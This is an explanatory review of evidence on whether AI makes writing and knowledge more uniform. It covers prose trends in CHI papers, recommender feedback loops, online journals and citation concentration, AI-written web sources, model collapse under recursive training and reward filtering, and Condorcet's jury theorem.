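Most studies of AI and scientific prose cover only titles or abstracts, or only a few recent years. Kosch and colleagues analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, covering every meeting from 1982 to 2026. The 2024 meeting was the first whose authors could have widely used AI tools, because they submitted their papers in September 2023.

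Between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, the words in papers became longer and a standard measure of reading ease fell by 24.1%. Both changes were larger than in any earlier three-year comparison. A program using only function words such as "of", "this" and "while" could distinguish papers before 2024 from later ones fairly well. It scored 0.864 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.581 for a similar split in 2014. Function words depend little on a paper's subject, so the change wasn't only in topic.

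But the vocabulary became more varied, not less. A measure of how long a text runs before its words begin to repeat rose by 18.9%. Kosch and colleagues also looked for wording that papers had in common. In samples of equal size, they calculated the share of four-word sequences that occurred in at least two papers:

| Meetings | Four-word sequences found in more than one paper |
|---|---|
| 2009–2020 | 0.37–0.41% |
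| 2021–2025 | 0.42–0.45% |
| 2026 | 0.39% |

Shared phrasing began to increase three meetings before authors could have relied on AI, and the increase disappeared in 2026. This timing fits poorly with the claim that AI has made scientific prose uniform. Kosch and colleagues conclude that AI sped up a change that was already under way.

The study can't separate AI's effect from other changes at the conference. The conference nearly tripled in size and attracted new authors, its subject matter shifted towards AI, and a word limit replaced the page limit in 2021. The study also doesn't follow the same authors over time, which would have helped.

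Its measures also cover only words and sentences, which can become more varied while ideas become more alike. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* reports that this happened in 372,793 personal statements to four American universities after ChatGPT's release. Qiu and colleagues had found much the same when they compared language models with one another. Two CHI papers could also share an argument without sharing any four-word sequence, and nobody has checked whether this is becoming more common.

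### Do writers react against machine-like prose?

Some researchers expect people to correct the problem themselves. 刘 reports that the anthropologist Alberto Acerbi thinks new cultural forms keep emerging on a small scale even as large-scale variety, such as the number of languages, declines. According to the article, people want to be distinctive, especially when they fear that readers will mistake their writing for a machine's, and a growing number avoid words and sentence patterns associated with AI.

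The CHI papers give some support for this. The word "delve" occurred 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022 and 0.64 times in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Intricate" and "showcase" rose and fell in a similar way. Kosch and colleagues also cite research that found several such words became rarer in early 2024, soon after people had identified them as typical of AI. But newer models may use these words less, so the decline may not come from writers' own choices.

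Other signs of AI writing kept spreading. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 per 10,000 words over the same years. Dashes between words, one of the most widely discussed signs, rose from 1.21 per 1,000 words in 2025 to 2.08 in 2026, the highest rate in the conference's history. A single year is thin evidence, but it points away from a general retreat from machine-like style. (AI-typical words have become more common in news articles too.)

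Style is also the easiest thing to correct. An analyst can delete every "delve" from a draft on the congestion charge and still have a draft that is organised around traffic and revenue and leaves out people who have no bus service. A shared framing is harder to resist because an analyst can't detect it from a single report.

People who feel that AI has made their writing less individual do not always resist it. In the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy AI users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who had written without AI. The participants were writing for a study, and someone whose reputation depends on a text may care more. The cultural resilience argument is plausible for novelists and columnists, whose readers value a distinctive voice, but less so for people who write routine reports, whose readers often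 expect a standard form.

### AI in professional writing

More than a billion people now use language models every week, according to Abdulhai and colleagues, and many want help with writing. Among professionals, researchers' use is the best documented. Kosch and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2024, up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of editing by a language model. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, received about 75,000 peer reviews for its 2026 meeting, and a detection program classified 21% of them as AI-generated, even though the conference prohibits reviewers from using AI to generate their reviews.

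These reviews are the field data most like analysts' reports, because a reviewer weighs evidence and recommends a decision. Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a person and one by a model, and used another model to list the strengths and weaknesses mentioned in each review. The AI-generated reviews gave scores about one point higher on average. They focused less on clarity and significance and more on whether others could reproduce the work or apply it on a larger scale.

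This is a difference in framing, which a reader can't correct by changing a few words. Both reviews concern the same paper, so neither fashion nor the choice of papers explains it. Differences between the reviewers still might, because someone who breaks the rules and has a model write a review may have less time or expertise than a colleague who doesn't, and might have judged the paper differently even without AI.

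Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave some consultants GPT-4 for a set of business tasks, including inventing a new shoe. These consultants' ideas were better on average than those of consultants without AI, but less varied. However, inventing a product is a creative task rather than an analytical one, and the chatbot, unlike a research agent, didn't search for evidence.

Nobody appears to have measured whether real reports by analysts, consultants or policy staff have become more alike since their authors began using AI. Such reports are hard to study because organisations keep many of them private and seldom pay two people to answer the same question independently.

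## Earlier cases: recommender systems and online journals

Recommender systems and online journals have a longer record than research agents. Recommender systems suggest products, films or podcasts based on data such as people's past choices, and online journals changed how scientists find papers. Both made searching easier, and researchers have studied whether people who used them ended up finding the same things.

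### A simulation of the feedback loop

A recommender learns from users' choices, but those choices depend partly on what it recommended before. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates this loop in communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items appear at every step, and an item's value to a user depends on the user's tastes and the item's attributes.

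At each step, every user chose one item that they hadn't chosen before. If item *i* was in place $n_i$ on the recommender's list and the user expected to get value $P_i$ from it, the user chose the item with the highest

$$n_i^{-0.8}\,P_i$$

Users therefore chose an item in tenth place over the top item only if they expected it to be about 6.3 times as valuable. The recommender is trained on such choices as evidence of taste, even when users chose an item mainly because it was near the top. It then ranks the item higher for similar users, whose choices add to the apparent evidence.

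To measure homogenization, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the user the recommender represented as most similar and calculated the Jaccard overlap between the items the two had chosen. They subtracted the overlap the same pair would have had with an ideal recommender, which ranks items by their true value to each user. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, so only the excess counts as homogenization.

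When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, halfway through, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they retrained at every step after the first ten, overlap stayed above the ideal level and kept growing, without a matching gain in value to users. This happened with all four realistic types of recommender. Users who got less value from their choices tended to have more excess overlap with their partners.

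The researchers also compared users paired at random. Among these pairs, a simple popularity list, which ranks items in the same order for everyone, increased overlap the most. Matching items' attributes to each user's preferences increased it the least.

These results depend on the assumptions that tastes never change, all users are equally active, and position on the list affects every choice. The simulated users also knew about 98% of an item's value before choosing it, so recommendations could add little information, and the simulation may understate their benefits. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting past choices to correct for the recommender's influence could reduce the excess overlap while increasing the value users received.

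### More variety for each person, less for everyone

Individual and collective variety can move in opposite directions. In an example from *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020), four users each consume a different item, A, B, C or D, until a recommender leads all four to consume both A and B. Each user now has twice as much variety, but the group consumes two different items instead of four. The same thing happens when a hundred analysts use agents that all return the same eight considerations about a congestion charge.

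Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, used a small model to explain how sales can become concentrated. A series of customers each buy one of two products, white or black. On their own, they would choose white with probability *p*. The recommender always suggests the product with more past sales, and customers accept the suggestion with probability *r*. If *X* is white's share of past sales, then

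$$P(\text{white}) = p(1-r) + g(X)\,r$$

where $g(X)$ is 1 if white is ahead, 0 if black is ahead and ½ if they are level.

Suppose customers would choose white 60% of the time on their own and accept half of all recommendations. The next customer buys white with probability 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.8 if white is ahead, and with probability 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.3 if black is ahead. In the long run, white's share approaches either 80% or 30%, depending largely on chance in the early purchases. Either way, sales are more concentrated than the original 60:40 split, and in the second case black gets 70% of sales even though fewer customers prefer it.

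This model can't represent individual variety because each customer buys only once. Fleder and Hosanagar therefore ran simulations with more products and actual recommender algorithms. They found that individual variety could rise while collective variety fell, because the recommenders led each person to new products but led similar people to the same ones. Giving popular products less weight didn't always prevent this. They also noted that a recommender can increase collective variety if it replaces a best-seller list, which favours popular products even more.

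In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in simulations based on the purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers. When the recommendation algorithms were regularly retrained, each customer's purchases became more varied, while total purchases became more concentrated on popular items. But customers' purchases became more alike only with some of the algorithms. Although the two effects are related, demand can become more concentrated without customers' purchases becoming more alike.

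### Two field experiments with opposite results

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed a two-week experiment from August 2013 with 1,138,238 users of a large retailer's Canadian website. About a tenth of visitors saw products that other viewers of the same item had also viewed, and another tenth saw products that its buyers had also bought. The rest saw no recommendations.

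Both types of recommendation concentrated sales on fewer product categories, and the type based on purchases had the larger effect. It raised the top category's share of purchases from 2.2% to 5.6%, and the top five categories' share from 10.0% to 14.5%. The variety of each customer's purchases hardly changed overall, but for films it rose while variety across all customers fell. More customers bought films from several genres, but they tended to explore the same genres, and comedy's share grew especially large. The results for individual customers are less certain because only 16,774 users bought anything, and most of them bought only one item.

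Less popular products still sold more than they did without recommendations. They lost market share only because sales of popular products grew faster.

Holtz and colleagues tested podcast recommendations on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, one group saw ten podcasts that a model had chosen based mainly on their music listening. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same age group, gender and country. Personalised recommendations increased podcast streams per user by 28.90%.

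| | Lee and Hosanagar | Holtz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Retail products | Podcasts |
| Control group | No recommendations | Popular podcasts for each demographic group |
| Variety within one user's choices | Little change overall, higher for films | 11.51% lower among listeners |
| Variety across users | Lower | 5.96% higher |

The Spotify figures for variety cover only people who played at least one podcast, and personalisation changed who did. A separate estimate for people who would have listened in either group also showed a fall in individual variety. The rise in variety across users may come partly from the extra listeners that personalisation attracted.

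Holtz and colleagues attribute the opposite results to differences in algorithms, settings and measures. Another possible explanation is that Spotify's control users already received recommendations, with everyone in the same demographic group seeing the same ten podcasts. Replacing a shared list with personal lists is likely to make people's choices more varied, as Fleder and Hosanagar expected for best-seller lists. Neither experiment tests the long-term feedback loop, because both lasted only two weeks and Spotify's recommendations stayed fixed throughout.

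### Did online journals narrow science?

Online journals are a closer parallel to research agents because their users were researchers looking for sources. In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, Evans (2008) combined citation records from 1945 to 2005 with data on which journals were online between 1998 and 2005 and how far back their online archives went. The citation database held 34 million articles.

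Evans compared each journal and each subfield with itself as more of its issues went online. The statistical models accounted for the general trend over time and for the length of articles and their reference lists. They gave these estimates for an average journal or subfield:

| Additional years online | Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Average age of cited work, in years | 5.6 | Under 4.5 |
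| 5 | Different articles cited from a journal | 600 | 200 |
| 5 | Different articles cited in a subfield | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| 10, commercial access only | Concentration of citations within a journal | 0.088 | 0.105 |

The Herfindahl index measures concentration by summing the squares of all articles' shares of citations. An index of 0.088 is equivalent to citations spread evenly over about 11 articles, and 0.105 to 9.5 articles. Free online access was an exception to the pattern, as it slightly reduced concentration within journals.

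Evans attributes the narrowing to how people read. Browsing printed volumes exposes readers to loosely related articles, while searching and following links quickly leads them to work that others already cite. The Scholarly Kitchen (2008), a blog about academic publishing, similarly attributed the narrowing to the tools that rank and link articles rather than to online access itself. But Evans had no records of how the citing researchers searched, so this explanation is an inference from citation patterns.

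The narrowing of citations may also be an improvement. Harnad argued in *Are Online and Free Online Access Broadening or Narrowing Research?* (2008) that researchers used to cite whatever they could afford to access, but with everything available, they could cite the best papers and ignore weaker ones. Citation counts alone don't show whether researchers are choosing better papers or conforming.

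### Measures, data or the comparison?

Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008) reached the opposite conclusion in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*. They counted the citations that more than 27 million papers received within two and five years of publication. In medicine, the most cited 24% of papers published in 1990 received 80% of the citations within two years. For papers published in 2005, the figure was 33%. It rose from 23% to 28% in the natural sciences and engineering and from 19% to 28% in the social sciences. The humanities showed no clear trend.

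The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, applied four methods to the same core set of journals from 1980 to 2020. They measured concentration with the Gini index, and the table shows how much it changed over the period:

| What the researchers counted | Uncited articles included | Uncited articles left out |
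|---|---|---|
| Citations received by each year's articles | Down 5–8% | Mostly down 0–2.5% |
| References made by each year's articles | Down 5–8% | Up 4–7% |

Leaving out uncited papers can reverse a trend. Suppose five of ten papers receive four citations each and the other five receive none. Later, the uncited five receive one citation each, while the rest still receive four. Among all ten papers, the Gini index falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Among cited papers only, it rises from 0 to 0.3, because the calculation now includes the five papers with one citation each.

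But uncited papers can't explain the whole dispute. Evans used the Herfindahl index, which ignores them, and Larivière and colleagues found that this index had also fallen, even when they calculated it from reference lists. Both studies drew on the same family of citation databases, so different data probably don't explain the dispute either. However, the Herfindahl index tends to fall as a literature grows. If citations spread evenly over 200 papers instead of 100, it drops from 0.01 to 0.005, even if researchers are citing a smaller share of the available papers.

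The most important difference is what each study compares. Larivière and colleagues describe how concentration changed over time. Evans estimates how concentration would have differed if journals hadn't gone online, and reports that the number of different articles cited rose every year. Citations could therefore have become less concentrated overall while online access slowed the change. Kozlowski and colleagues attribute much of the long-term decline in concentration to the growing role of Asian and European research. That growth could have hidden a narrowing effect of online search. In their data, the decline ended between 2005 and 2010, and concentration then levelled off or rose, depending on the method.

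Even so, Evans's largest estimates are hard to reconcile with the overall trend. If five more years online cut the number of articles cited from a journal by two-thirds, other factors would have had to triple that number to keep the total from falling. Larivière and colleagues conclude that the effect is either marginal or an artefact, but they didn't include online availability in their analysis. The evidence is therefore compatible with some narrowing from online search, though probably less than Evans estimated.

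### What carries over to research agents

The mechanism Evans proposed applies directly to agents, which also search and follow links and may rely too much on prominent sources. But reading another loosely related paper takes an agent little time, so agents could also recover some of the breadth that researchers lost when they stopped browsing. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who used language models discovered more diverse earlier work, which supports this possibility.

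Unlike recommenders and journal databases, an agent also writes the synthesis. Two analysts who find the same evaluation of a congestion charge through a search engine can still interpret it differently, but if an agent summarises it for them, both may start from the same interpretation. The same overlap in sources could therefore reduce variety more when an agent writes the synthesis, and measures based on items or citations wouldn't detect the additional loss.

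Spotify's model also differed from a rubric for report quality in being personalised. It was designed to predict what each listener would like, which favoured recommending different podcasts to different people. A rubric usually applies the same criteria whoever is asking. In this respect it resembles the popularity list, which made randomly paired users most alike in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues. The comparison is loose, because people ask agents different questions, and an agent that accepts the premise of each question will also give different users different reports.

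The narrowing in the simulation also required repeatedly retraining the recommender on choices it had influenced. An agent trained on rubric scores doesn't learn from its readers' choices in this way, although its reports can later become sources or training data. The recommender results therefore don't show that agents will become more alike with each round of training.

The effect of agents on variety also depends on what they replace. A personalised recommender can increase variety when it replaces a best-seller list, but an agent is more likely to replace an analyst's own web searches. Wright and colleagues found more varied claims in search results than in the output of language models, even when the models had retrieved passages. But few analysts read 40 search results before they write, so reports written without an agent may have drawn on much less of that variety.

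Finally, the dispute about uncited papers also applies to studies of the sources that AI systems cite. Allaham and Diakopoulos's Gini index covers only domains that received at least one citation, so it could rise even as AI systems cited more websites. To tell whether agents' sources are narrowing over time, researchers would also have to count relevant pages that no agent cites.

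## Model outputs that return as sources and as training data

Suppose a research agent writes a report on a city's congestion charge, and the city posts it online. Another agent may find the page and cite it. A developer may collect it to train a new base model. Developers can also train a model directly on a stronger model's answers, as DR Tulu's developers did with GPT-5. All three routes can make the first report's framing more common. Citation can begin as soon as a search engine lists the page, while training affects only later models.

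### AI-written pages among the cited sources

Allaham and Diakopoulos looked for AI-written pages in their audit of AI search engines using Pangram, a program that estimates whether a person or a model wrote a text. It rated 3,056 of the 19,154 pages with extractable text (about 16%) as likely or highly likely to be AI-written.

The share of cited pages that were AI-written was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. By topic, it was 16.3% for health, 13.3% for the environment and about 11% for politics. Most of these figures are below the overall share because they also count pages without extractable text in the total. Allaham and Diakopoulos name the environment as the topic with the most AI-written sources. It had the largest number of AI-written pages, but health had a higher share.

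Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts written by people before 2022 or on 200 texts that the researchers had generated with recent models. But it missed about 31% of 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same proportion of AI-generated pages among those cited, the true share of cited pages that were AI-generated would be about 23%. False alarms would change the estimate less. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged 1.5% of human texts, which is possible despite its perfect score on 200, those errors would account for less than a tenth of the pages it flagged.

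The AI-written pages came from 1,754 domains, two-thirds of which supplied only one page. A varied list of sources can therefore contain many pages written by a few models. Factually, a website that describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool", was one of the larger suppliers, and Pangram classified all 28 of its cited pages as AI-written. Copilot cited Factually more often on politics than any other AI-written source, and in those cases it was summarising what another AI system had already summarised.

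This audit covered AI search engines, not research agents. If Google's research agent cited AI-written pages at the same rate as Gemini, about 12 of the 79 sources in a typical report would be AI-written. The audit also didn't compare the claims on AI-written pages with those on other pages. AI-written pages could make reports more alike by repeating common claims, or less alike by adding different errors.

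### AI text on the web and in the news

Estimates of the AI-written share of the web depend heavily on what counts as AI-written. In *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite classified 65,000 English articles from a public archive of the web. It counted an article as AI-written if a detector attributed more than half of the text to a model. By this standard, new AI-written articles overtook new human-written ones in November 2024. In *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content*, Ahrefs, a search-marketing software company, checked 900,000 new pages from April 2025. It found that 74% contained some AI text, but only 2.5% consisted entirely of it.

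These figures are not directly comparable with the 16% of cited pages, because the studies used different detectors and AI search engines also cite older pages. Both companies work in marketing, where AI-written articles are a common product.

News articles show a smaller change. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, first identified words that a model overuses. For each language, Juzek gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021, then compared its completions with the original second halves. In English, the verb "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's completions and 16 of the originals, counting about twelve words from each.

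Juzek then tracked the 20 most overused words in each language in real news. From 2020–2021 to 2023–2024, their frequency rose in 26 of the 34 languages, by 15.1% on average across all 34. It rose 25.5% in English and 70.8% in German, but fell 29.9% in Japanese and 33.2% in Persian. Words that the model and people had used about equally often became 4.5% less frequent.

The words the model overused also had similar meanings across languages. Verbs for emphasising or highlighting were among the 200 most overused words in 24 languages, and nouns for importance or priority were among them in 20. Journalists who write in unrelated languages may therefore be adopting the same emphasis.

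The evidence is only correlational. The mix of news sites in the collection changed from year to year, and Juzek couldn't correct for this. The increase also shrinks to 9.9% when measured using the top 50 words instead of the top 20. A rise in the use of particular words doesn't mean that the articles have become more alike. Juzek cites a study of English news by Fitterer and colleagues (2025) that found more AI-style vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenization.

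### How repeated training can lose variety

If developers train new models on this text, those models partly learn from earlier ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a process called model collapse. A model first loses rare content, the "tails" of the distribution. Later, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

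The simplest example uses a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which a mean and a variance fully describe. Someone draws *n* samples from the original curve and estimates both numbers. The next "model" receives *n* samples from the estimated curve and nothing else, estimates the numbers again, and so on. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate measures the spread of the samples around their own mean, which is slightly closer to them than the true mean is. As Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, note, one such fit lowers the expected variance by a factor of (*n* − 1)/*n*. After *t* rounds,

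$$\mathrm{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^t \sigma_0^2$$

With 100 samples per round, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds. Rare content shrinks much more. In the original curve, about 4.6% of samples lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, but after 100 rounds only about 0.1% lie that far out, if the mean hasn't moved.

Shumailov and colleagues' theorem uses a corrected estimate of the variance, which doesn't shrink on average. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, explain that the variance in each run still tends to zero. The average holds steady because the variance grows in a few runs. With 100 samples per round, half of all runs would have less than about 36% of the original variance after 100 rounds.

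Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, Meta's OPT-125M, on Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned each generation of the model on text that the previous one had produced. Later generations predicted the real articles less accurately and produced more of the sequences to which the original model assigned a high probability. They also produced some text that the original model would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

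How quickly a rare item disappears depends on how often it occurs. Suresh and colleagues proved that if a word occurs λ times in the original data, the probability that it survives *k* rounds is at least

$$1 - e^{-\lambda/k}$$

The same calculation applies to any item that a model either reproduces or omits. An argument that occurs 50 times in the data has at least a 99% chance of surviving ten rounds, while one that occurs five times has at least a 39% chance. If few texts about congestion charges mention people without a bus service, the argument about them is much more likely to be lost than the argument about traffic.

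### Narrower models can still differ from one another

Model collapse doesn't necessarily make different developers' models more alike. When Suresh and colleagues simulated 25 runs of the Gaussian example, the distribution narrowed in every run, but each run settled around a different mean. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, the variance lost within runs becomes variance between their means. After 100 rounds of 100 samples, a run retains about 37% of the original variance on average, and the other 63% is between runs.

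A hundred developers who each trained only on their own model's output could end up with a hundred narrow but different models. If they all trained on the same pool of text, their models would tend to become more alike. The web is closer to the second case, because several developers collect many of the same pages. Homogenization therefore depends on whether developers train on the same data as well as on how much of that data is AI-written.

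### What changes when old data remain

The Gaussian example assumes that every new model learns only from its predecessor's output. But nobody deletes the existing web when a new model appears. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in every round with adding the new output to all earlier data. In a simple linear model, where *c* is the error after the first round, the expected test errors after *n* rounds are

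$$\text{replace: } c\,n \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \leq \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c \approx 1.64\,c$$

After 100 rounds, the squared error is 100 times its starting value if each round's output replaces the earlier data, but about 1.6 times if the data accumulate. In round *i*, the newest output makes up 1/*i* of the accumulated data, so the noise it adds to the error is proportional to 1/*i*².

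The researchers also trained small language models on short children's stories over several rounds. Test error rose when each round's output replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to the old data. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the variety of human writing survives.

Rare content can also disappear even when the error is bounded. In an experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating the data preserved major differences such as gender, but the generated faces no longer seemed to include glasses and other accessories. Similarly, a collection of reports might keep the main positions on a congestion charge but lose the less common considerations.

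Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, unlimited growth in error, vanishing variance and the loss of rare data. In one image experiment, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because error had increased, while Gerstgrasser's team said the model had avoided it because error had stopped growing. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a Gaussian process that counts as collapse when measured by its variance but not when measured by its distance from the original distribution.

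Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic or unlimited growth in error is unlikely under realistic conditions. But they expect models to lose some rare data, and consider it unclear how much and how quickly. That expected loss matters more for the variety of analytical writing than the unlikely growth in error. Schaeffer was also one of Gerstgrasser's co-authors, so the two papers aren't independent.

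Turgeman and Tirer studied a more realistic arrangement, in which each round adds a mixture of human and model data and the learner can't tell them apart. In their Gaussian model, the estimates eventually approach the true distribution with any fixed share of fresh human data, and the share determines how fast. If less than half of the new data comes from the model, the expected squared error of the estimated mean shrinks at the best possible rate, halving each time the total amount of data doubles. At 90% model data, the same mathematics implies that halving the expected squared error takes about 32 times as much data. A steady supply of new human writing can therefore prevent collapse in theory but still leave models inaccurate for a long time.

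### Filtering by a shared quality score

Developers rarely train on unfiltered model output. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a typical process removes near-duplicates and incoherent text, then keeps the examples that a reward model or judge scores highly. Filtering can remove errors before a new model learns them. But if the reward model or judge scores common arguments higher, as all six evaluators in the debate study did, filtering may also remove good but unusual text.

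*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of repeated training on selected outputs. In each round, a generator produces many candidates, a reward function selects among them, and the next generator learns to reproduce the selected ones. A candidate with reward *r* is selected with probability proportional to $e^r$. Suppose half of all reports on the congestion charge focus on traffic and half on fairness, and the reward is one point higher for traffic. The share focusing on traffic rises to about 73% after one round and about 95% after three.

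The result can be different if two reward functions alternate. Suppose one favours reports on traffic, the other favours reports on fairness, and each makes half the selections. Falahati and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, both kinds of report survive. Let *g* be the difference between a reward function's score for its own favourites and its score for the other function's favourites. If *g* is the same for both functions and other small differences are ignored, the long-run share *a* of reports on traffic satisfies

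$$\frac{0.5-\kappa}{1-\kappa} \leq a \leq \frac{0.5}{1-\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = e^{-g}$$

as long as κ is below 0.5. With a difference of 2 points, traffic ends up with between 42% and 58% of the reports. With a difference of only 0.5 points, κ is 0.61 and the theorem no longer guarantees that both kinds survive.

Using several judges therefore preserves variety only if their preferences differ enough. The experiments with DR Tulu did not rule out that judges from different companies prefer much the same reports. If they do, alternating between them may preserve little more variety than using one.

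Keeping the old data may not be enough to prevent this narrowing. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) compared accumulation with and without a filter in the Gaussian example. With 100 samples per round and no filter, a formula from earlier work implies that about 98% of the expected variance remains in the long run. But if a filter keeps only the samples closest to a fixed target, the variance tends to zero even though all earlier data remain. The filtered samples gradually outnumber the original ones and pull the distribution towards the target.

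Qiao and colleagues consider institutions such as hospitals, which can check synthetic data only against their own patients' records. A hospital may reject a realistic record because it has never treated a similar patient. In the researchers' experiments, comparing the data with a combined reference from several institutions reduced the loss of variety. By analogy, a developer might judge reports against several framings of a question instead of a single ideal answer.

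The theorems in both papers assume that no new human data arrive after the start. Turgeman and Tirer include new human data but no filter. The web has both new human data and filtering, so none of these results predicts what will happen there. They do indicate that shared quality criteria would be harmful if developers filtered a growing pool of model output by similar scores and added little unfiltered human writing.

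### Training on another model's answers

Variety can fall much sooner when developers deliberately train a model on a stronger model's answers, as happened in Olmo 3's fine-tuning. The data for this kind of training can consist almost entirely of the stronger model's answers, while pretraining data mixes model output with a great deal of human writing.

Different developers' models can also become more alike by training on the same model's outputs, even if the text on the web stays the same. The theory of model collapse covers this case poorly because it usually describes one model trained on its own output. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that little research has examined the long-term effects of models deliberately training on one another's data.

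Outputs from several teacher models may contain more framings than outputs from one. But if the teachers were trained on one another's outputs, counting them overstates how varied their examples are.

### People can narrow knowledge without retraining

Writing can also become more alike while the models stay the same. *Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes the technical loop of retraining from a social one, in which people adopt model-written language and pass it on. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, compared the two in a mathematical model of writing style. If author *i* prefers style $r_i$, the shared model has style *q*, and all authors give the model's style weight λ, the author eventually writes in style

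$$p_i = (1-\lambda)\,r_i + \lambda\, q$$

The difference between two authors is then

$$p_i - p_j = (1-\lambda)(r_i-r_j)$$

which doesn't depend on *q*. At λ = 0.6, only 40% of the original difference remains, whether or not the developer retrains the model on the authors' texts. Retraining changes the style they converge towards, but not how far apart they remain. Personalised models that learn from each author's own writing can preserve more of the differences.

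This result concerns style and assumes that each author's preferences stay fixed. That assumption may fail for knowledge, because people can stop looking for views they rarely encounter. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models this. People in the model can pay full price to learn from the whole range of knowledge, or a lower price to learn from an AI system that covers only the centre of that range. They choose by comparing the price with the value they expect, and their choices determine what the public knows.

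Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to interview people without a bus service about the congestion charge, and eight hours to produce a report with an agent. The analyst will do the interviews only if they seem worth the extra two hours. But if few analysts do them, few learn how valuable they can be, so the next analyst may underestimate them too. In Peterson's standard simulation, a 20% discount on AI-generated knowledge left public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as they were with no discount.

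People in this model can avoid collapse because, unlike the generators in the Gaussian example, they can choose where to get their information. When rare knowledge is neglected, finding it becomes more valuable, and people who notice this can start looking for it again. Whether collapse happens depends on how quickly they notice and how much cheaper the AI system is.

The simulation also assumes that AI makes common knowledge easier to obtain than rare knowledge. This is plausible for a chatbot that answers from memory, but AI search can also make obscure sources easier to find, as Kusumegi and colleagues' results suggest. One could test the assumption for research agents by comparing how much time they save people in finding common and rare arguments. If they save as much time on rare arguments, Peterson's mechanism gives little reason to expect people to stop looking for them.

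## When agreement between inquirers costs knowledge

Agreement does no harm when it comes from clear evidence, but it can also make a group less reliable. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have worked out when this happens, using simple models of groups trying to find something out.

### Eleven judges and one verdict

The oldest of these models is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. Several judges vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each judge is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half. Their verdicts are independent, so one judge's error doesn't make another's more likely. For an odd number *n* of judges, the majority is right with probability

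$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

which approaches 1 as *n* grows. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 78% of the time with three judges and about 92% with eleven.

Now suppose that half the time, all eleven judges give a shared verdict, which is also right 70% of the time. The majority is then right in about 81% of cases (0.5 · 0.92 + 0.5 · 0.70). Each judge is as accurate as before, so the whole decline comes from the loss of independence.

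The shared verdict also makes agreement misleading. When eleven independent judges are unanimous, they are right about 99.99% of the time, because eleven separate mistakes rarely coincide. With the shared verdict, a unanimous panel is right only about 71% of the time, because nearly every unanimous decision is one verdict repeated eleven times. When the panel is divided, its majority is right 92% of the time, because the judges disagree only when they work independently. A reader who counts eleven agreeing votes as eleven pieces of evidence will be most confident in unanimous decisions, which are less reliable than divided ones.

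The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that shared evidence, concepts or methods can make votes correlated even when voters don't influence each other. Suppose a flawed official evaluation of a congestion charge misleads analysts, so that each reaches the right conclusion only 40% of the time. If they otherwise work independently, a majority of eleven is right only 25% of the time, and adding more analysts lowers that percentage further.

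The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, and philosophers disagree about whether questions of value have one.

### How alike are models' errors?

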